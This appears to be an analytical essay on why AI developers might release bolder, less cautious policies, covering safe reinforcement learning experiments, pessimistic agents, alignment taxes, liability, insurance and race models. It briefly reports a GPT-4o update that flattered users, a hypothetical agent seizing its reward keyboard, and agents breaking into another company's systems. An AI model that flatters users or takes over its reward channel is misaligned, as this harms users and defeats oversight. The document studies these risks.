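In simulation, the algorithm stayed within its safety limits on all five tasks where the real dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. It matched or beat every competing method that also did so. The algorithm was then trained on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Across five repetitions, the car always stayed within the safety limit and eventually earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy it started from.

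This is evidence for the first premise, because the cautious policy from the simulator left about half the available reward unclaimed. On the project's web page, Wendl and colleagues attribute the weak performance of such starting policies to their pessimism. A developer who released only the simulator-trained policy would lose a lot of performance. But the car recovered the reward without exceeding its limit by gathering real data while the cautious policy supervised it. The loss came more from insufficient knowledge of the real car than from the limit itself.

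Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, studied a problem that arises as a policy becomes safer. The policy causes fewer violations, so its data contain fewer examples of what leads to one. Its estimates of danger then get worse, and it starts to make mistakes again. To fix this, they added a second policy that tries to violate the limits as much as possible while staying fairly close to the first policy's behaviour. When more than 95% of recent states look safe, the second policy collects half of the data. The method runs in a simulator, so the extra violations harm nobody.

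Yang and colleagues tested the method on 14 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks with safety limits. They also ran it without the violation-seeking policy. The table gives results for six tasks late in training, with violations measured as the average number of unsafe steps per episode:

| Task | Violations without the second policy | Violations with it | Return without the second policy | Return with it |
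|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a goal | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| Push a box | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2,809 | 2,832 |
| Walker, speed limit | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2,787 | 2,620 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 2.23 | 0.33 | 2,948 | 3,119 |

Violations fell on every task that had a measurable number of them. Return rose on three tasks and fell on three, mostly by amounts similar to the variation between repeated runs, so the gain in safety came with little or no loss of return. Some older methods did worse on both measures. In the driving task, one averaged 0.90 violations and a return of only 1.5.

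The violation-seeking policy is also an explorer that nobody would want to sell, since its only aim is to break the rules. Developers are therefore not tempted to deploy it in place of the cautious policy, but they are still tempted to loosen the cautious one.

Yang and colleagues' cautious policy gives each action a danger score, which is higher the sooner it predicts a violation. An action certain to lead to a violation in 76 steps scores about 0.1. The policy pursues reward while the score is below a threshold and focuses on reducing danger when it is above. Yang and colleagues varied this threshold on eight tasks and compared the results with those of PPO, a standard learning method that ignores violations. At a threshold of 0.05, the policy earned 88% of PPO's return with almost none of PPO's violations. At 0.1, it earned 94% of the return with 0.3% of the violations, and at 0.2 it earned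 96% with 1%.

A developer could therefore gain about nine percentage points by moving from the strictest setting to the loosest. Most of the gain came from the first step, which fits Paternain and colleagues' proof that loosening a limit brings diminishing returns. Not all of the individual tasks followed this pattern. The humanoid did best at the middle setting, and the box-pushing robot did slightly better at the strictest setting than at the loosest.

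A benchmark that counts unsafe steps gives a scrape and a fatal collision the same weight, so a policy that averages 0.09 unsafe steps per episode may be very safe or may occasionally do something terrible.

### Caution against harm without precedent

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent addresses harms that nobody has seen or thought to list. It plans for the worst among its most probable hypotheses, and β sets how much of its total belief they must cover. In symbols, it chooses the policy π that solves

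max over π of [min over the kept hypotheses ν of V(π, ν)]

where V(π, ν) is the reward that policy π would earn if hypothesis ν were true. One credible hypothesis under which a plan goes badly is enough to make the plan unattractive.

Suppose the warehouse robot assigns a 90% probability to the loading bay being safe and 10% to it having a hidden collision risk of one in a hundred trips. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortcut is worth 0.6 if the bay is safe and 0.1 if it is not, while the corridor is worth 0.5 either way. The shortcut is worth 0.55 on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes it. An agent with β = 0.95 must keep both hypotheses, so it values the shortcut at 0.1 and takes the corridor. If the bay is safe, this agent loses 0.1 on every trip.

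The agent can correct its beliefs by learning from its mentor. At each step it picks one hypothesis about the world and one about how the mentor behaves, both at random according to their probabilities. It estimates what the mentor would earn if both were true, and defers to the mentor if that exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. It therefore defers most often when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

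If the mentor keeps driving safely through the bay, the hypothesis of a hidden risk becomes less probable. The agent with β = 0.95 can discard it and take the shortcut itself after watching 75 safe trips, while the more pessimistic agent with β = 0.999 needs to watch 469. If the mentor never uses the bay, neither agent learns that the bay is safe.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero. They also proved that only the mentor will cause any event below a chosen level of complexity for the first time, with a probability that the designer can bring as close to 1 as they wish by raising β, the agent's level of pessimism.

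Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantees are weaker than Jin and colleagues' theorem because they compare the cautious agent with its mentor rather than with the best possible policy. An agent that only matches a human expert would satisfy Cohen and Hutter's theorem but could lose badly to a competitor's system that far exceeds the expert. Their safety theorem also applies equally to good and bad events. A β high enough to prevent an unprecedented disaster may also prevent an equally simple unprecedented success, unless the mentor achieves it first.

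Cohen expects a more pessimistic agent to be less likely to surpass human performance, though he has not proved it. He is also unsure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to make people confident in its safety. The ideal agent requires too much computation, so a practical version would need shortcuts in its reasoning, and those might break the safety guarantee.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that any method that ignores what people value can both rule out every catastrophe and be useful enough to replace other AI techniques. He notes that an agent with a very high β might always defer to its mentor, which would make it pointless. The proof that the agent eventually stops deferring does not fully answer him, because it puts no limit on how long that takes. Gaskett's 2003 experiments with an older, simpler kind of worst-case agent, which Cohen and Hutter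 cite, support his concern. In those experiments, extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Shah nonetheless thinks people underrate the basic idea that an AI system would avoid the worst outcomes if it never did anything drastic in an unfamiliar situation.

Cohen also argues that much less pessimism might be enough in practice than the theorem requires. Suppose an agent considers two explanations for its rewards, that they depend on whether its operators are satisfied or that they depend on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. An agent that believed only the second might seize control of the keyboard. To avoid this, a pessimistic agent needs only to keep the first explanation among its credible hypotheses, because under that explanation seizing control would go badly. β then only has to be high enough to include one fairly plausible hypothesis, which is much easier than ruling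 out every simple event that has never happened. The argument is informal, and nobody has shown how high β would have to be for a real system.

Caution about ordinary error can therefore leave performance unchanged, or even improve it, when an explorer has covered the situations that matter. Caution strong enough to rule out unprecedented harm may reduce performance, because it means giving up many new actions that would have turned out well. A developer can measure that loss but not the benefit, since the harm has never occurred.

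## What one developer gains and risks by releasing the bolder policy

The argument's second premise is that a developer gains from the bolder policy's better score but has less reason to care about the harm. Competition makes a better score more valuable, but even a company without rivals would want one, since customers pay more for a product that does more.

### What developers pay for caution

By early January 2023, Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, had described three "taxes" on aligning an AI system in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: a performance tax (lost ability compared with the unaligned system), a development tax (the money and effort alignment takes) and a time-to-deployment tax (the delay before release). A developer that keeps the split may face all three.

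Leike proposed measuring a performance tax by the extra computation needed to recover the lost performance. Suppose the safer model matches the other only if it answers every question twice and submits the better answer, a method called best-of-2. It then uses twice the computation, which is a tax of 100%. If it needs the best of four answers on only a tenth of its tasks, the three extra answers add 30% to its computation. (Leike gives 40%, which counts all four.) This measure applies to caution only where more computation can restore the performance. A pessimistic robot that avoids a shortcut because it lacks data may keep avoiding it no matter how long it computes.

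Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch between models and many would eventually leave a supplier that charged 10% more. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which had stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though he noted that the products differed in other ways. He also cited InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, as an example of a negative tax. People preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, even when it was more than 100 times smaller.

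The 10% figure was a judgement rather than a measurement, and the costs that developers have reported since then vary widely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, screens conversations with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic reports that an early version raised computing costs by 23.7%. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware, puts the cost of the newer version at about 1% and reports that it refused only 0.05% of harmless queries over a month. Developers can make such screening cheaper by running a quick check on everything and a thorough one only on what the quick check flags. A check that costs 100 times as much as the task adds just 10% to the total if the developer applies it to one task in 1,000.

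Other safety measures still require a lot of computation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) considers replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can reach similar ability and is easier to monitor, but uses more computation.

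Safety training methods also differ in how much they affect general ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety data. The set that improved safety more also reduced general ability more. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal effect on general ability from adding synthetic documents to a model's ordinary training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such results, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a gain in one requires a loss in the other.

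Anthropic knowingly accepted a performance tax when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If a classifier flags a query, a less capable model answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. But in biology the company blocked almost every query. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that it expected to frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, so Anthropic in effect chose the performance tax over a time-to-deployment tax. In August it retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks to the less capable model by about 85%. It has tightened other safeguards, and when it redeployed Fable 5, it added a classifier that flags harmless coding requests more often.

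Fable 5's safeguards restrict what users can do with the model, not how boldly it acts, so they are only indirect evidence about the split. Still, they suggest that a leading developer will sometimes give up performance to avoid a harm that has not yet happened.

### A loss that testing would probably miss

Suppose a developer can release either a bold policy or a cautious one for the same kind of task. The bold one earns more but is more likely to cause a loss of 500,000.

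| Policy | Earnings per task | Chance of the loss | Average loss per task | Average result | Chance of no loss in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 90 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 40 | 90.5% |
| Cautious | 80 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 79.5 | 99.9% |

The bold policy earns 39.5 less per task on average than the cautious one, but it will probably cause no loss in a trial of 1,000 tasks. In that case the developer will record earnings of 90,000 for the bold policy and 80,000 for the cautious one. If the bold policy does cause one loss, its average for the trial falls to −410 per task, so no trial of this length can give a result near its true average of 40.

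A trial without losses is also weak evidence of safety. A manager who thinks the bold policy's risk per task is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000 should lower the probability of the higher risk only from 50% to about 48% after 1,000 tasks without a loss. The bold policy is better on average only if its risk is below about 1 in 48,000, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 143,000 tasks without a loss.

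Data build up much faster once the product is in use. At a million tasks a year, the bold policy would earn an extra 10 million but cause about 100 losses, costing 50 million in total. A developer that tracked its losses would soon notice. A rarer, larger loss could stay hidden for much longer. If the bold policy instead loses 5 billion once in 100 million tasks, its average is still 40 per task, but a developer running a million tasks a year has about a 90% chance of seeing no loss in ten years.

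Even a developer that knows the true risk may prefer the bold policy if other people bear most of the loss. Let s be the share of each loss that the developer pays. The bold policy then earns the developer 90 − 50s per task and the cautious one 80 − 0.5s, so the two are equal when

s = 10 / 49.5 ≈ 0.20

A developer that pays less than about a fifth of the losses does better with the bold policy, although everyone together does worse. This threshold is the bold policy's extra earnings (10) divided by its extra average loss (49.5). If the extra earnings were 20, the threshold would rise to about two fifths. If they were above 49.5, the bold policy would be better on average even for a developer that paid for all the losses.

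### Who pays when the loss comes

Legal liability can raise s above the threshold even if victims recover only part of their losses. If victims can prove the cause of half the losses, and courts award 60% of the damage in those cases, s is 0.3 and the developer prefers the cautious policy. If victims can prove the cause of only a quarter, s falls to 0.15 and the developer prefers the bold one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers developers unlikely to be liable for various harms from interactions among many AI agents, because it would be hard to establish who caused them.

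Contracts can also make a developer pay. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without a limit. For any loss covered by such a promise, s is close to 1 as long as the company can pay.

A bankrupt company cannot pay its victims more than it owns, so in the example, a developer with assets of less than about 101,000 prefers the bold policy even if the law makes it liable for the full 500,000. Using financial figures from mid-2025, Trout considered which AI companies a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt. He thought bankruptcy was extremely unlikely for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but plausible for startups such as Mistral and Cohere. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might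 have been able to raise the money from investors.

Trout nonetheless concluded that limited assets were not the main problem. Even a company with few assets has a reason to be careful, because it would also lose its future profits if it went bankrupt. But a startup that is running out of money may worry more about slow growth than about a rare accident, because slow growth is more likely to make it fail.

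Insurance can raise or lower s. Suppose an insurer covers the part of each loss above 50,000 and charges the same premium whichever policy the developer releases. The developer's s is then 0.1, so it prefers the bold policy. Economists call this weaker incentive to take care "moral hazard". If the insurer instead knows the risks and charges accordingly, the premium and the losses the developer still pays itself add up to about 49.5 more per task for the bold policy than for the cautious one, which gives the developer the same incentive as if it paid every loss in full. Insurers can also inspect a company or refuse to cover it.

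Developers may be unable to insure against the largest losses. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, and notes that existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure. According to Sellers, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. It also discloses a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. An uninsured company with large assets would bear much of the loss from a disaster itself, but if the company were small, most of the loss would fall on the victims.

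An accident can also damage a developer's reputation, but its rivals may share the damage. The backlash from the public and regulators after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant hurt the whole American nuclear industry. Trout expects a serious AI accident to have a similar effect, so each developer would bear only part of the damage from its own carelessness. The nuclear companies already had liability insurance, which did not prevent the accident. Afterward, they set up a body to inspect one another's plants and a jointly owned insurer that requires membership of that body and uses its inspections to set premiums.

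A developer that is liable for every loss may still release the bold policy if it underestimates the risk. Suppose it believes that the bold policy's chance of a loss is 1 in 50,000 when it is actually 1 in 10,000. It then expects 80 per task from the bold policy and 79.5 from the cautious one, so it releases the bold one. A trial of 1,000 tasks would probably not correct the mistake. Trout thinks overconfidence is common in a young industry with many startups.

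### An update that users liked

OpenAI has described a case in which favourable measurements outweighed a warning. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

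OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, the model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' response, despite the testers' impressions, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

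By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's published guidelines for its models.

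The case supports part of the second premise. A developer released a version that did better on what it could measure, although some of its own experts had doubts about something it could not measure. The users who liked the new version were among the people it could harm, so their approval was a poor guide to whether it was good for them.

In other respects, the case differs from abandoning the split. The update was not an exploring policy, and OpenAI had not knowingly made it less cautious. OpenAI did not mention pressure from competitors in its account. The fault appeared in ordinary conversations and became obvious within days, whereas a tail loss might not appear for years. OpenAI then withdrew the version its test users had liked, which suggests it bore enough of the harm itself to act. It also promised to block future releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even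 when user tests look good.

### How much safety a developer will buy

In June 2026, Buck Shlegeris discussed a model of how developers make such choices in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In the model, a developer is willing to give up a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. Someone who wants more safety can therefore either invent measures that sacrifice less usefulness or persuade the developer to give up more.

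Shlegeris applies the model to two kinds of developer. A "rushed reasonable developer" has the same values and beliefs as the person who wants safety, but circumstances force it to hurry. It might believe a disaster would follow if a less careful company caught up. In the numerical example, this developer counts the whole loss, so it would release the bold policy only if the time gained were worth more than 39.5 per task.

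Shlegeris uses the term "limited political will" for a developer that cares less about the risk but makes concessions to people who care more, such as employees who might resign. If its s is 0.1, it gains 5.05 per task from releasing the bold policy. Employees could persuade it to release the cautious one if it would lose more than that from their resignations. The concession would be small relative to its benefit, since it would leave everyone together 39.5 per task better off.

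Under the model, a developer might also loosen its caution setting only partway. In Yang and colleagues' robot experiments, the first tightening of the danger threshold reduced return slightly, and the second reduced it by about three times as much. A developer willing to give up only a little return for safety might make the first change but not the second. It would then release a policy bolder than the most cautious one available, but much safer than one that ignores violations.

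Shlegeris warns that the model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then does whatever satisfies those people with the least burden to itself, which may not reduce risk the most. A law could in principle avoid this by setting a maximum level of risk and letting the developer choose the measures, but Shlegeris thinks such a law is implausible because he expects companies to impose risks so high that a government that believed the risks were real would take far more drastic action.

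This limitation matters because a company under pressure to keep the split could comply and still loosen the policy it releases. Shlegeris suggests judging a demand partly by whether outsiders can verify it and whether it would still work if the company did not sincerely want it to.

### Whether reliability sells

A developer might choose the cautious policy without outside pressure if customers were willing to pay for reliability. Trout expects competition to encourage safety in this way when accidents happen fairly often and cost customers money. For example, companies have been slow to use language models for core financial work because the models generate false information, and a developer that solved this problem would gain a large advantage.

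Trout does not expect the same for rare catastrophes, because preventing them gives a developer no clear or dependable advantage. If an AI system fails once in 100 tasks, a business that gives it 1,000 tasks will see about ten failures. If it fails once in 10,000, about nine in ten such businesses will see none. A business with 100,000 tasks would see about ten failures even at the lower rate, so a few large customers could discover a risk that small ones miss. However, Trout notes that commentators think business customers would struggle greatly to assess all the risks of a complex system that keeps changing.

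Experience in other industries suggests that customers respond to rare disasters, but only after they happen. Trout cites research showing that demand for air travel fell after fatal accidents. This gives an airline a reason to prevent crashes if it expects to be in business when one happens, but it does not help a passenger compare two airlines that have never crashed.

Insurers have more reason than most customers to think about rare losses in advance, because they have to pay for them. Many are now avoiding the risk. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI from their coverage. By November, such exclusions were spreading through general liability insurance and insurance against professional mistakes, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas,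 2026). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market divided over AI, with no clear standard.

These exclusions could make reliability more valuable, because a business without cover must pay for an AI system's mistakes itself. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, warns that the lack of cover could discourage businesses from using AI at all. But an exclusion for all AI applies equally to cautious and bold products, so it doesn't reward a developer for releasing the cautious one.

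A developer would get that reward if insurers could tell the two products apart and charged customers less to cover the cautious one. Several companies have begun selling insurance specifically for AI. Trout works for one of them, so he has a stake in the idea. He says these products cover only small and medium-sized accidents, and that it is too early to tell whether they make developers more careful.

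## How rivals change the choice

A developer that would keep the split if it had no rivals may abandon it because of what a rival does or might do. Suppose two firms sell similar products, and each must release either a bold policy or a cautious one. The table shows their profits, with firm A's first.

| | B is cautious | B is bold |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 10, 10 | 3, 14 |
| A is bold | 14, 3 | 6, 6 |

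If B is cautious, A earns 14 by being bold and 10 by being cautious. If B is bold, A earns 6 by being bold and 3 by being cautious. A therefore earns more by being bold whatever B does, which economists call boldness dominating caution. The same holds for B. Both firms release the bold policy and earn 6 each, although each would earn 10 if both were cautious.

Now suppose that each bold firm expects to pay 5 in liability for the harm it causes.

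| | B is cautious | B is bold |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 10, 10 | 3, 9 |
| A is bold | 9, 3 | 1, 1 |

Caution now dominates, because a cautious firm earns 10 rather than 9 if its rival is cautious and 3 rather than 1 if its rival is bold, so neither firm has to trust the other. As with the liability threshold for a single developer, a smaller charge may not be enough. A charge below 3 leaves boldness dominant. At 3.5, a bold firm earns 10.5 against a cautious rival but only 2.5 against a bold one, so each firm wants to do the opposite of the other, and one of them will probably end up bold. Only a charge above 4 keeps both firms cautious.

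These results assume that the bolder product wins customers and that each firm estimates its liability correctly. The profits leave out harm to people who receive no compensation. The results also assume that the firms choose once, at the same time, and cannot make binding promises.

Firms that choose repeatedly can punish each other. Suppose two firms choose every month and value each month's profit at 90% of the previous month's. Each stays cautious until it notices that the other has become bold, and then stays bold forever. A firm that secretly switches to bold earns 14 a month until its rival notices and 6 a month from then on. Switching is more profitable than staying cautious only if the rival takes seven months or more to notice. Gradual loosening is therefore a greater threat to mutual caution than an open switch, because it is hard to see from outside.

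### A race with one winner

In the table, a firm can only be bold or cautious. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models n teams that choose how much safety to give up as they race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

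A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking, because a team can gain at most 1 point by dropping all its precautions.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the solution takes a few steps. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has raised the chance of disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

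s = μ / (e × n)

so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The model gives the following chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row. More information also raises the risk, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers it from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

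Releasing a bolder policy is one way to lower s. Developers can see from public leaderboards how close their rivals are, so under this model, leaderboards make the split harder to keep. But the teams in the model run a single race and never see or respond to one another's safety choices.

### Firms that can watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for such responses. Two firms continually choose how fast to advance, up to a maximum speed of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g < 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by β for each unit of its rival's. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety.

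The outcome depends on how the risk of disaster compares with two cutoffs:

- (1 − g)(α − β) is the extra growth in profit that each firm gets if both race instead of pacing. If the risk is below this, the firms race.
- (1 − g)α is the growth that a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the risk is above this, racing forever is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not.

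Between the cutoffs, either outcome can last. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at a rate of g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Raising g to 0.9 lowers them to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes pacing possible at much lower levels of risk.

In the payoff table, a firm gains by being bold when its rival is cautious. But when a disaster would ruin both firms, each may prefer caution as long as the other is cautious too, and the difficulty is being sure of that. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new models stay hidden for a time L before release, which lets a firm secretly build a lead of (1 − g)L. For risks between the cutoffs, pacing may last only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it.

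An earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies firms that can stop but never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite point, provided the risk eventually outweighs the profit from continuing. If they find out too slowly, both can end up racing forever, which makes disaster certain. A firm also has no reason to stop if it thinks its rival is probably the type that never stops. Faster detection does not always help, because it also tempts each firm to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped.

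Transparency usually helps in these two papers, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger, but the findings concern different kinds of information. Knowing how capable a rival is can make a firm hurry, while firms can deter breaches of restraint if they can detect them promptly. An agreement to keep the split would need prompt detection of breaches, and might be safer if firms knew little about each other's capabilities.

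### How much of the hurry comes from competition

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how rivalry affects the speed and risk of AI development. In the model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

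The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would behave that way. What the model adds is the comparison with the common rule and an account of the difference. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab requires 8.25 points:

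| Reason for wanting to arrive sooner | Points per month |
|---|---|
| Profits that come sooner are worth more | 0.25 |
| The lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.50 |
| Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning the prize | 7.50 |

The contest accounts for most of the difference here, but its share depends on the assumed danger. Gan also measured how much of the gap in catastrophe risk closes when the contest is removed, averaging over the order in which the two forces are removed. The contest explains 65% of the gap when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%.

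One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three slows to the speed the rule would set, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the rule would bring. In this model, a developer that was the only one to keep the split would therefore make the world somewhat safer, but its rivals would not follow suit.

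Extra safety work can also lead labs to speed up. When Gan raised every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing labs raised their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%. Similarly, a developer whose cautious policy became safer might loosen it and lose some of the gain in safety.

All three 2026 models concern how fast firms develop AI. They apply to the choice between a bold and a cautious policy only to the extent that deploying the bolder one, like developing faster, gives the firm an advantage while creating a danger that all firms share. This condition holds if the bold policy's failure could ruin the whole industry, but much less well if the likely harm is a collision with a forklift, which does little harm to the firm's rivals and may even bring them customers.

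### An experiment with paid participants

In theoretical models, firms calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people actually behave. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies in a technology race. Their analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

In each round, both players chose a safe move, which took them 1 step forward, or an unsafe one, which took them 1.5. Each earned 1 unit if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. When it ended, the player further ahead won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Participants received £2 for taking part and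 a bonus of up to £5.

Unsafe moves put the winner of the race at risk of a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who had played unsafe half the time under the 60% cap had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

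The table shows what a player could expect to earn over a race of average length by always making the same choice, and how often participants chose the unsafe move from the second round on.

| Risk cap | Safe against safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against unsafe | Unsafe moves observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 56% |
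| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 56% |

Between these two fixed strategies, unsafe play dominates at the 10% cap, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At the higher caps, the best reply is to match the rival's strategy, much as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, which failed. They expected a cap of 90% to produce more safe play than a cap of 60%, but the rates were almost identical. They also expected people's general risk appetite, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. They added the 10% cap after seeing the early results. Unsafe play was more common there than at the higher caps, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

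The clearest other pattern was that players copied their opponents. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Players who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe move. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe opponent, those further ahead were instead estimated to be more likely to repeat it. These patterns came from a search done after the main predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm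 them.

Such an experiment can show that certain incentives are enough to produce a behaviour in ordinary people, but not how often firms behave that way. A company has lawyers, a board, a reputation and far more than £2 at stake, and it can analyse a decision for months. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment does not show whether people would have played safer without one. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a firm whose customers or neighbours bear part of the harm has more reason to be bold. The copying is the most useful finding for the split, since it suggests that one developer's visibly bold release could prompt others, and that visible caution might spread too.

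In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, including the risk that competition would push developers to release unsafe systems. On average, the experts gave this risk a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if current practices continued. They put the chance no higher than 10% if governments and companies took practical precautions. These figures are opinions, but they suggest that the experts thought the pressure could be reduced.

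### What an agreement would have to verify

Two firms that both prefer earning 10 to earning 6 have a reason to agree to stay cautious. Leaders of AI companies have expressed a similar preference. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI had paused parts of its development of advanced models after its agents broke into another company's systems.

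An agreement to keep the split would require an outsider to check which policy a firm had deployed and how cautious that policy was. The main proposals so far were designed for other purposes, and none clearly provides for either check.

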